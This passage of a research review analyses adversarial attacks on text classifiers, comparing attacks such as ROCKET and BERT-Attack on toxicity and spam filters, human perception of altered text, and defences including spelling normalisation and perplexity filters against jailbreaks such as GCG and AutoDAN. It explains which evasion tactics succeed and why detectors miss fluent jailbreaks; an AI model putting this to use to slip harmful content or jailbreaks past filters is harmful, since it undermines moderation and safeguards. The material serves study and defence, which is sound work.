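They also objected that word-level attacks often query the victim model hundreds of times for a single text. Their last objection was that many of these attacks need a synonym database or a language model, while the people who post hate speech on social platforms try simple tricks and usually know nothing about language processing.

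Chen and colleagues prioritize attack success, validity and a low number of queries. They treat small perturbations, fluency and good grammar as secondary goals, which an attacker should sacrifice when they conflict with the first three. Spam and fake news are a partial exception, since they also have to persuade someone.

### Ten security datasets

Chen and colleagues surveyed earlier attack papers and found that most had tested on tasks such as classifying film reviews, where nobody has much reason to evade the model. They built a benchmark called Advbench from ten public datasets, two for each of five security tasks: misinformation, disinformation (mainly fake product reviews), toxic language, spam, and leaks of sensitive information. As the target of the attacks, they trained a separate BERT model on each dataset. These models classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered test texts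 correctly, depending on the dataset.

They also built an attack, ROCKET, to imitate what ordinary users do. It combines crude character-level edits with padding by unrelated words and needs no language model or synonym list. They compared it with five published attacks, all restricted to decision-only access. Four of these appeared earlier, including DeepWordBug, which they ran at two strengths. The fifth, SememePSO, swaps words that share the same basic units of meaning.

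| Attack | Hate-speech tweets: success | Queries | Wikipedia comments: success | Queries | Spam, two datasets: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 12.5% | 201.7 | 0.2%, 0.1% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 20.2% | 268.9 | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 40.4% | 450.7 | 2.2%, 1.4% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233.1 | 51.9% | 539.3 | 0.9%, 1.0% |
| DeepWordBug, lighter | 56.4% | 21.4 | 35.9% | 45.7 | 0.1%, 0.0% |
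| DeepWordBug, heavier | 85.4% | 21.7 | 57.6% | 45.9 | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 64.2% | 78.9 | 1.1%, 6.5% |

On the tweets, the two attacks with the highest success rates were crude. But BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET on five of the ten datasets, including both sets of sensitive emails, where it succeeded over 90% of the time and ROCKET 82% to 85%. ROCKET needed fewer queries than BERT-Attack on all ten datasets.

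Almost none of the attacks worked on spam. On the first spam dataset, four of the seven attack settings had success rates below 0.7%, the share of unaltered emails that BERT misclassified. The comparison is rough because the 0.7% includes legitimate emails that BERT marked as spam. Chen and colleagues blamed the low success rates on the restricted access and the distinctive features of these tasks.

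Length probably mattered too. ROCKET's success rate was at most 7.2% on each of the four datasets whose texts average about 300 words or more, and at least 38.7% on each of the other six, whose texts average about 100 words or fewer. A long email gives the classifier many separate clues, and an attack has to overcome most of them. But the long texts also come from different tasks from the short ones, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of length and task.

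Advbench drops the requirement that an attack stay close to the original text, but every attack still has to start from a given text. A real spammer, like the one Gilmer and colleagues describe, could instead throw away a 300-word email that keeps failing and write a short new one.

### Did the message survive?

An attack that gets past the filter by deleting the insult is useless to someone who wanted to insult another person. Chen and colleagues therefore defined validity separately for each task and had human annotators judge it. For toxic language, the altered text had to remain abusive.

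Three annotators compared each altered text with its original and voted on a score of 2 if the harmful meaning fully survived, 1 if it was ambiguous, and 0 if it was gone. They judged 100 pairs per attack for toxic language and another 100 for fake reviews. On toxic language, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack averaged 0.35.

Word swaps can badly distort a short text. In one obscene sentence about a toaster, the PWWS attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", which is a synonym only when "toaster" means a person who drinks a toast. Chiang and Lee found that most PWWS swaps similarly use a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

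Multiplying success by validity gives a rough idea of how often an attack does the whole job. Since each text scored 0, 1 or 2, half the average score is the largest share of texts that could have kept their message fully:

$$\text{passes with full message} \;\leq\; \text{success rate} \times \frac{\text{mean validity}}{2}$$

On the hate-speech tweets, this gives 72.4% × 0.99, or about 72%, for ROCKET and 56.8% × 0.175, or about 10%, for BERT-Attack. The validity scores come from a mixture of the tweets and the Wikipedia comments, so the table below averages the success rates across both datasets, and likewise across the two review datasets.

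| Attack | Toxic text: success | Validity (0–2) | Passes with full message, at most | Fake reviews: success | Validity (0–2) | Passes with full message, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11% | 0.87 | 5% | 14% | 1.71 | 12% |
| PWWS | 15% | 0.94 | 7% | 44% | 1.27 | 28% |
| BERT-Attack | 49% | 0.35 | 9% | 69% | 0.45 | 15% |
| SememePSO | 59% | 0.69 | 20% | 46% | 1.56 | 35% |
| DeepWordBug, lighter | 46% | 1.45 | 33% | 26% | 2.00 | 26% |
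| DeepWordBug, heavier | 72% | 1.03 | 37% | 41% | 2.00 | 41% |
| ROCKET | 68% | 1.98 | 68% | 68% | 1.78 | 60% |

On fake reviews, BERT-Attack and ROCKET fooled the classifier almost equally often. When only valid adversarial examples are counted, ROCKET's success rate is about four times BERT-Attack's. These estimates assume that the 100 texts represent both datasets equally. A different sample would change them somewhat, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

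### Keeping the message and staying close are different things

ROCKET preserved the abuse best, but it changed the text far more than any other attack. On the tweets, its average edit distance was 1,083 characters, compared with 22 for BERT-Attack, and it added about 45 grammar errors per text. Most of the changed characters were padding beside the insult, which stayed readable. BERT-Attack made few changes, but they were more likely to alter the words that made the tweet offensive.

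DeepWordBug allows a more controlled comparison because its two settings differ only in how heavily they alter the text. On the tweets, the heavier setting raised the edit distance from 9 to 19 characters and success from 56% to 85%. But validity on toxic text fell from 1.45 to 1.03, so the upper limit for passing with the message intact rose only from 33% to 37%. On fake reviews, validity stayed at 2.00 and the limit rose from 26% to 41%.

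An attacker has a reason to limit changes to a text, which is to keep the message clear to readers rather than to hide the changes. A short insult depends on one or two words, and if the attacker garbles those, the reader won't understand the insult either. A fake review has dozens of words of praise, so the attacker can garble more of them without losing the message.

The usual definition of an adversarial text requires a minimum similarity between the original *x* and the altered text *x′*. For someone trying to get a message *m* past a filter *f*, a better definition would be

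$$f(x') = \text{allowed} \quad \text{and} \quad R(x', m) = 1$$

where *R* is 1 if the intended readers get the message from *x′* and 0 if they don't. The original text does not appear in this definition at all.

An attack can meet either definition without meeting the other. If a spammer adds three paragraphs about gardening to an advertisement, its similarity to the original drops sharply, but the reader can still find the phone number and call it. Changing one digit of the phone number barely affects similarity but makes the advertisement useless.

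### How much the benchmark can show

Chen and colleagues tested only one victim model, BERT, and acknowledged this as a limitation, explaining that ten datasets had used up their computing resources. A filter that splits words into pieces differently, or one trained on misspelled text, could have produced a different ranking.

The comparison with ROCKET also put most of the other attacks at a disadvantage. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack were built to use confidence scores, and without them they get no feedback until the label changes. TextFooler's 10.4% therefore mostly reflects the loss of those scores and doesn't show that near-paraphrases rarely fool a filter.

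Attacks built for decision-only access that aim for high similarity already existed in 2022, but Chen and colleagues did not include one. In the HQA-Attack experiments described earlier, such attacks fooled BERT on nearly every text, with up to 1,000 queries per text. That limit is over fifty times the number ROCKET needed on the tweets. These attacks might have succeeded more often than ROCKET while using far more queries.

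ROCKET also has a realism problem, because Twitter limited posts to 280 characters at the time and a tweet with a thousand characters of padding would not have fit in a single post. The validity scores show that the abuse remained readable in the padded text, but they don't account for this limit.

This weakens the numerical comparison, because the attacks differ in the access they require, their methods and their search budgets, as well as in how close they stay to the original. It doesn't affect the argument that a filter can't penalize distance from a text it has never seen.

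### What do people who evade filters actually do?

Chen and colleagues based their picture of real attackers partly on their own intuition and practitioners' experience. Their five printed examples are posts from Chinese social media, three with character-level changes and two with distracting extra words. Other researchers have looked for broader evidence.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers in practice use simple tactics. A gradient shows how a model's output changes when the input changes slightly, and computing it requires access to the model's parameters. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

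Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. When they examined a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

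This evidence can't rule out subtle attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "safe" verdict, so it wouldn't have been among the uncertain cases. The incident database likewise contains only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". As of May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited their work for the lack of concrete evidence that any attacker had done so.

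An attacker who doesn't compute gradients could still make careful changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would run much the same search as a gradient-based attack, but with random guesses. The attacker could apply a similarity requirement to those guesses if it were useful.

Apruzzese and colleagues' other case studies support Chen and colleagues' emphasis on efficiency. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, the first of which were designed to block large-scale attacks, such as repeated probing. The final decision was also delayed, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each attempt. An attack that needs 4,000 queries for one email, as BERT-Attack did on the first spam dataset, would be unlikely to succeed there.

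Query counts don't measure all the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so the winners may have used fewer queries by spending more of their own time.

The most direct evidence for text comes from how people respell words online. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted over 600,000 human-written variants from about 18 million texts, including social media posts and news comments. People stretch words ("dirrrty"), hyphenate them, or swap in letters that keep the sound ("republikan"), and a reader can recover the original by sounding out the word.

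Research attacks produce rather different spellings from the ones people write. Le and colleagues used such attacks to misspell five common swear words, then checked which misspellings at least 50 different Reddit users had written. This was true of 52% of the misspellings from TextBugger, an attack that tries to imitate human typos, and none of the 31 from DeepWordBug. In a larger check against 34 million news comments, the shares were 7.1% for TextBugger and 0.27% for DeepWordBug. When human raters compared comments altered by TextBugger with comments that used real people's spellings, they more often judged the ones with real people's spellings to be closer to the original meaning.

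Le and colleagues searched those human spellings for the most damaging ones and fooled BERT on 71% to 82% of texts across three datasets of abusive language. That search used confidence scores, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. They also tested random respellings on Google's Perspective API, a toxicity detector that news sites and forums used. Its precision, measured on toxic comments, fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they respelled half of each sentence. Casual respelling therefore helped an attacker a little, and most of the danger came from trying many variants.

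Le and colleagues argued that someone running a large manipulation campaign still needs texts that look human-written, because platforms and their moderators remove those that look machine-made. Texts with human-written respellings can meet that need even though the changes are plainly visible.

### Coded spelling as an everyday habit

Many people who respell words are not attackers in the ordinary sense. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) describes "algospeak", in which social media users deliberately shorten, misspell or replace words, such as "seggs" for "sex". *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a searchable database of such spellings from Reddit and Twitter, notes that people use them for various reasons. Some of the spellings are themselves jokes or insults, so a count of respelled words overstates how often people try to evade a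 filter.

For the largest recent study, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected over 200,000 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the creators altered words in their captions. Zhao compiled 2,067 altered terms but counted only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, so the full number is higher. The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to other kinds of video, because Zhao chose film summaries partly because they contain so much violence and sex.

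These creators usually left the soundtrack unchanged. Viewers hear the original word while reading the altered one, so they can still understand a caption that differs greatly from the original. A similarity score computed on the caption alone would not account for the audio.

The study also shows why a tactic's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Zhao concluded that creators respond to what they believe about moderation, whether or not the platform restricts a given word. Many avoided terms like "most" and "first", apparently because Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims. Zhao did not measure whether the altered captions were more likely to get past the platforms' filters.

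### Filters that can read misspellings

Most of the results so far come from BERT-class filters. A large language model is trained on large amounts of misspelled text and may recognize a respelled word as easily as a person does. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested how this affects the attacker's trade-off.

They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to about half of each, using seven strategies, from respelling to code words. They gave the 700 resulting texts to seven language models. Each model judged whether a text was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to reconstruct the original words, as a stand-in for a reader trying to understand the message.

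The most detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It still flagged over 80% of the statements when words were respelled as non-words at the heaviest level of alteration. Code words were much better at evasion, and 80% of the statements got through with four of them in a sentence. But a single code word cut correct reconstruction to 40%.

Fillies and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how many altered words it took for detection and reconstruction to fall to 50%. With code words, it took about 2.7 for detection and 0.85 for reconstruction. With paraphrases, the figures were 4.4 and 0.76. In both cases, it took far fewer altered words for the stand-in reader to lose the original wording than for the filter to miss the misinformation.

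In the 2022 results, DeepWordBug's heavier setting fooled BERT on 85% of hate-speech tweets, whereas GPT-4o-mini still caught most respelled misinformation. But the filter wasn't the only difference between the two experiments. DeepWordBug kept searching until it found a version that worked, while Fillies and colleagues altered words in a fixed order without adjusting to the model's answers. An attacker who tried many versions would probably succeed more often than they did.

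The reconstruction test is also a harsh measure of understanding, because it requires nearly the exact original words and can fail a paraphrase that keeps the whole message. More importantly, the same language model served as both the filter and the reader. Algospeak works when people share context that the filter lacks, and this test leaves little room for that advantage. Fillies and colleagues had no human participants, so their experiment can't show how many of the messages that got past the filter would still have made sense to their intended readers.

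## Does it matter if a person will read the text?

People often read the same texts that an automatic filter checks. A phishing email has to convince the person who opens it, an insult has to reach its target, and a human moderator may look at either. An attacker's requirements for an altered text therefore depend on which of these people will read it.

Phishing emails, fake reviews and fake news have to be natural as well as valid, because they must seem real to the people they are meant to deceive. An insult only has to be understood, and someone shopping for illegal goods may also put up with any spelling that leaves the offer readable. Human moderators make these attacks harder, because a harmful meaning that is clear to the audience is usually clear to them too.

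| Reader | Validity | Naturalness | Closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to deceive | essential | essential | no direct value |
| Someone to insult or reach openly | essential | mostly optional | no direct value |
| A human moderator | exposes the post | may keep the moderator from seeing it | no direct value |

The last column is the same throughout because none of these readers sees the original. Staying close to the original can still help indirectly if it was clear and natural, since small changes are less likely to make it unclear or unnatural.

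### What people noticed in nine word-level attacks

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 texts. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by nine word-level attacks on a small version of BERT. The researchers left out character-level attacks because they considered misspellings easy to notice and correct.

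Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, one at a time. They labeled each review positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals as positive or negative. They thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals.

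| Attack | Original label kept | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| No attack | 88.8% | 21.4% |

For the last four attacks in the table, validity did not differ significantly from that of the originals. BAE and CLARE did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both use a language model's suggestions, which can read well even when they reverse the meaning. That fits with the fairly low suspiciousness of their texts.

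In their survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues also grouped the texts by perturbation rate, up to 40%. Texts with more changed words were more suspicious and less clear, but they were no less likely to keep their label. Differences in perturbation rate also complicate the comparison between attacks, because FGA and IGA never changed more than 20% of the words.

In a second task, participants were told how many words an attack had changed and picked out 52.38% of them. Random picks would have found roughly a quarter, judging by the perturbation rates of the texts in that task. When participants did not know the number, they found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they already suspected.

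Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate at which they suspected the original texts.

The survey's result on grammar is doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the texts where they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those where they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant the grammar was fine. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, bad grammar raised suspicion. The scores for individual attacks also suggest this mistake. CLARE had the most errors of any attack when people saw its texts alone and the fewest when they saw them beside the originals, while BERT-Attack showed the reverse.

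### Are such attacks impractical?

Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that existing attacks are "impractical in real-world scenarios where humans are involved", but the survey doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

The survey's participants knew that a program might have replaced some of the words, and they had to say whether it had. Ordinary readers get no such warning. Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, tested the effect of a warning by having 117 people manage 50 emails in a role play and telling only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half took longer over their decisions and were better at telling phishing from real emails, rather than just more suspicious of everything. People reading reviews for their own purposes would probably notice less than the survey's participants did.

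Half of the reviews in the first task were altered, which is also unlike real life. Under those conditions, a review that people called computer-altered really was altered about 74% of the time. If only one text in a hundred were altered, and people kept the same rates of suspicion, the figure would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6033}{0.01 \times 0.6033 + 0.99 \times 0.2143} \approx 3\%$$

A moderator who deleted everything that looked computer-altered would then delete about 35 ordinary texts for each adversarial one.

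Choosing sentiment as the task could have biased the validity result in either direction. Word swaps may damage a short insult more than a review, as Chen and colleagues' annotators found. A fake news story depends on names and claims, and an attack could garble those without changing whether the text sounds positive or negative.

Short, informal reviews may not be typical either. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which is about attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports that people with experience of academic writing found synonym swaps difficult to detect, even when they knew that someone had attacked the paper.

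Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the right criteria depend on the use case and the attacker. Their results are a real problem for anyone who wants a careful reader to believe a word-swapped review is genuine. They provide much less evidence about hurried readers, and almost none about readers who don't care whether a computer altered the text.

### Degrees of suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Crowd workers rated 603 sentences from film reviews and four altered versions of each, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). No worker saw two versions of the same sentence.

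| Version | Mean suspiciousness | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi (imitates typing mistakes) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |
| All altered versions | 2.42 | 27% |

People were far less suspicious here than in the earlier survey. They judged 27% of the altered sentences to be probably or certainly altered, ten percentage points more than for the originals. In the earlier survey, the gap was 39 points. Tonni and colleagues pointed out that their figures come closer to the earlier ones if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. But the share then rises to 71% for altered sentences and 61% for originals, so the gap is still ten points.

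The amount of alteration probably explains some of the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately covered the whole range of perturbation rates, and over a quarter of the ratings in their first task were for texts with 35% to 40% of the words changed. Tonni and colleagues did not select texts by perturbation rate. This can't be the full explanation, because the ranking of the attacks also changed. Tonni and colleagues found BAE more suspicious than TextFooler, the reverse of the earlier result, and did not know why.

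The workers also often disagreed with each other. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three.

These workers, too, knew that a computer had altered some of the sentences. In a smaller follow-up with 750 sentences, Tonni and colleagues also told workers, correctly, that most of the sentences were altered. The mean score of the altered sentences rose from 2.42 to 2.64, but that of the originals rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42. Unlike the warning about phishing, this information made people more suspicious without making them better at telling altered sentences from originals.

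Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion ratings with eleven automatic measures of similarity between the altered sentence and its original, and found almost no relationship. The strongest correlation was −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that suspicion always fell as similarity rose. All four attacks limit how much a text can change, so the relationship could be stronger for larger changes. Within the range that researchers usually study, though, choosing the text with the higher similarity score would do little to avoid suspicion.

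Attackers can directly optimize for low suspicion. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings, with moderate success (a correlation of 0.52), and modified TextFooler to reject versions with a high predicted score. They compared the modified and ordinary attacks on 23 texts on which the ordinary attack had done badly, and people found the new version more human in 18 of them.

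### What if the reader can see the original?

In a later study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers showed crowd workers each original text beside TextFooler's altered version, with the changed words highlighted. The workers rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.94 for 603 film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews.

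The study then looked at three kinds of change that might strike people as odd: a changed name, such as "porcelain" for the country China; a word form that no longer fits the sentence, such as "technician" for "technical"; and a foreign word, such as the French "lois" for "bill". Only changed names had a significant effect, with an average rating of 3.12. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in how distant people rated the texts.

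Tonni and colleagues next took the 449 customer reviews with a score of 4 or 5 and ran TextFooler again with rules against all three kinds of change. New ratings were better for 247 of them, and the average for the whole set improved from 2.82 to 2.54. That improvement is hard to interpret because the new average uses the second version only where it scored better and keeps the first version otherwise, so it could not have got worse. Most texts also had only one rating, and those that someone happened to rate harshly would tend to do better with a second rater even if nobody had changed them.

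In the customer review experiment, the writer may have a reason to want the altered text to stay close to the original. The victim model guessed the writer's gender, and the study mentions privacy as an application. People who want to hide their gender from such a model still want the published review to give their own opinion of the shop. They know the original because they wrote it.

### A convincing text needs no original

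Attackers who want to deceive people no longer have to start from an existing text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The fake reviews seem natural without having to stay close to an original, though they are not adversarial examples, because nobody altered an existing text to make them.

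In phishing, naturalness involves more than smooth wording. In a user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One group gave an average of 2.75 to phishing emails that language models had written using the target's social media posts, while the other group gave an average of 4.44 to real phishing emails. The first group rated genuine office emails as more suspicious than the generated phishing emails, with an average of 3.11.

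The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, so somebody had already recognized them as phishing, which probably exaggerates the difference. The participants were also not the targets of the emails and could not check the personal details. But the ratings within the first group are still useful, since they show that emails seemed more suspicious when they were less personal (a correlation of −0.49) and when the sender was less credible (−0.44). Comparing an email word by word with an earlier draft would measure neither how personal it is nor how credible its sender is.

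Staying close to the original text can even work against a deceiver. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used true and invented personal stories. GPT-4o rewrote the invented ones to seem true, once for human readers and once for a simple word-counting classifier. People then rated how detailed each story was, because true stories tend to contain more detail.

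| Invented stories rewritten for | Similarity to the original | Gap between true and invented stories in human ratings | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | −0.04 (none) | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.95 | 0.36 | 51% |

The gap is measured in standard deviations and was 0.30 for the unaltered stories. The rewrites aimed at the classifier reduced its accuracy to chance and stayed closer to the originals, but people could still distinguish them from true stories about as well as before. This makes sense, because a lie that lacks detail will still lack detail after a few words have changed. The rewrites aimed at people changed the stories more and removed the gap. The effects are modest and apply to readers who judge by detail. When Kleinberg and colleagues simply asked people whether the unaltered stories were true, their answers were no better than chance.

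A rewrite can also change much of a text's wording and keep its meaning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite the same kind of story to mislead a newer classifier. Another 349 people judged whether the rewrites still followed from a short summary of the story. The model's rewrites were rated as well as the originals. The human rewrites were rated worse, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. Among the remaining texts, the model made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people.

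The check was loose, since a rewrite could change many details and still match a three-sentence summary. It also doesn't show that the rewrites would fool a human reader. But it suggests that the damage in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey came from swapping words one at a time, and that a language model rewriting whole passages may not cause the same damage.

### Readers who only have to understand

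Visible changes matter much less when the attacker doesn't need to hide them from the reader. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) tested whether people still found comments toxic after obvious misspellings and added words. They took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and had ten native English speakers rate either the original or the altered version of each. The 800 ratings showed no significant loss of toxicity. The original got the higher average toxicity rating 14% of the time.

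This was a small test, and half of the comments weren't toxic to begin with. In the worst case, if all of the comments in that 14% were toxic, then 28% of the toxic comments seemed milder after the changes. Even then, most of the abuse remained despite obvious changes to the text.

People who post abuse seem to accept this trade-off. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) built a test set from toxic words that social media users had altered themselves, and found that these texts still misled classifiers. A user study in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that people could readily recognize harmful content that moderation systems based on large language models missed.

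Naturalness still has some value here. A threat may be more frightening if it looks carefully written. A racist post meant to recruit bystanders has to persuade them, so it belongs partly with the deceptive texts.

### What a moderator sees

Making an altered post look natural generally doesn't help an attacker get it past a human moderator. A moderator may notice a crude alteration, but moderators remove abuse and illegal offers for their content, and a post that keeps its meaning for the audience generally keeps it for the moderator. The raters in Kurita and colleagues' test were, much like moderators, outsiders judging how toxic a comment was, and the odd spelling did not stop them from recognizing the abuse.

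Subtlety matters more before the moderator gets involved. As Yang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, an automatic system screens every post first and may pass doubtful cases to a person. Other users can also report a post. The chance that a post stays up is then roughly

$$P(\text{stays up}) = p\,(1 - m h)$$

where *p* is the chance that the filter lets the post through without blocking it, *m* is the chance that a moderator then reviews it, and *h* is the chance that the moderator recognizes the harm. Odd spelling may raise *m*, but if the post is valid, *h* is high either way.

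A crude alteration can work better for an attacker than a subtle one even if moderators review it more often. In an invented example, a subtle alteration gets past the filter 40% of the time and a crude one 60%. Moderators review 10% of the subtle posts that get through and 20% of the crude ones, and they recognize the harm in 95% of the posts they review. About 36% of all subtle posts then stay up, compared with about 49% of all crude ones. If moderators reviewed 50% of the crude posts that get through, only about 32% of all crude posts would stay up, and the subtle alteration would work better.

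None of these studies measured how much odd spelling raises the chance of a review. The effect on reports of abuse may be small, because the person most likely to report an insult is its target, who reports it because the message is clear. Buyers of illegal goods have little reason to report an advertisement they were looking for, although other people may come across it.

Staying close to the original text could even make human review more likely. A search for the most similar version, like HQA-Attack's, tends to end near the filter's decision boundary, where the filter's confidence is often low. If the platform sends low-confidence cases to moderators, that version may be among the first they see.

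An attacker can try to lower *h* by using code words that the audience knows and the moderator doesn't. Validity then depends on who is reading and has little to do with semantic similarity, since a good code word may be unrelated in ordinary language to the word it replaces.

The argument is weaker for deceptive texts, because their wording may not show that anything is wrong. A fake review can say exactly what a satisfied customer would say. A moderator has to decide whether it is genuine, so the attacker has to deceive the moderator as well as the customer. Clumsy word swaps could give the review away to either of them, so natural wording helps the attacker with both.

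## Are crude changes easier for automatic defences to catch?

A filter that has no access to the original text can't measure how far a post differs from it. But a platform can add a second automatic check for oddities in the post itself, such as misspellings or improbable wording. Zhang and colleagues had such a check in mind in 2019 when they argued that crude attacks would fail against real systems. Their argument is the best reply to Chen and colleagues' view that an attacker can ignore subtlety.

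The second check adds a condition to the attacker's task. With *f* as the filter, *m* as the message and *R* as the test of whether readers get it, an altered text *x′* now has to satisfy

$$f(x') = \text{allowed}, \quad d(x') = \text{not flagged}, \quad R(x', m) = 1$$

where *d* is the new check. The original text still does not appear. The attacker has to produce something that looks normal to *d*, and what counts as normal depends on what *d* measures.

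### Correcting the spelling

Normalisation converts unusual characters and spellings to standard ones before the text reaches the classifier. It can replace look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, remove invisible characters, and replace unknown words with the most likely known ones. If an attack changes "heart" to "herat", a spelling corrector can restore the word the classifier relied on, but it won't reverse a change from "heart" to "soul" because "soul" is spelled correctly.

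Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran successful adversarial examples through the LanguageTool proofreading service. This filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's misspelled examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. (The study is mainly about training, which a later section covers.)

This is strong evidence that a simple tool can stop most of one well-known crude attack. TextFooler's texts do contain errors, and Morris and colleagues found plenty of bad grammar in them with the same tool. The 7.31% probably reflects how Dyrmishi and colleagues used the tool, which was to correct spelling, and TextFooler's replacement words are spelled correctly.

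The 87.4% probably overstates how well a spelling corrector would work against misspellings written by people. Le and colleagues found that people rarely produce DeepWordBug's misspellings. People often respell a word by its sound, which can change many of its letters. The TikTok spelling "seggs" is one edit away from "eggs" and three from "sex", so a corrector that picks the nearest word would change it to "eggs" and make the meaning harder for the filter to detect than if the spelling had been left alone.

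Correction can also damage harmless text. A corrector that doesn't recognise Herat as a city in Afghanistan could mistake the name for a misspelling and make a news report nonsensical. Replacing Cyrillic letters because they may be disguises in English could corrupt ordinary Russian words.

### Looking for improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks text that is too hard for a language model to predict. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold at the lowest value at which the filter blocks none of the original texts.

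These filters had their clearest success against GCG, a 2023 jailbreak (an attack on a chatbot's safeguards). GCG adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request, and a search program optimises the string until the chatbot complies. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes two filters that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other computes it separately for each stretch of text, so that a long, ordinary prompt doesn't mask a short piece of gibberish.

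*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities from about 5.6 to 320 for unaltered requests and above 6,000 for most GCG prompts. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore have caught most of the GCG prompts without blocking any unaltered requests.

The same threshold would have caught none of the prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that produces fluent text. Their perplexities ranged from 12 to 270. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from GCG and three fluent attacks and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. This left only 213 of GCG's 1,040 prompts, but at least 1,038 of the 1,040 from each fluent attack.

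*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, using five different thresholds. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, and 346 successful jailbreaks got past it. The detector's creators had acknowledged that it would not work on prompts written by people.

Perplexity filters force an attacker to write fluent text, which rules out some very crude attacks, but they don't require that text to stay close to an original. A prompt written from scratch passes as easily as a careful paraphrase if the two have the same perplexity.

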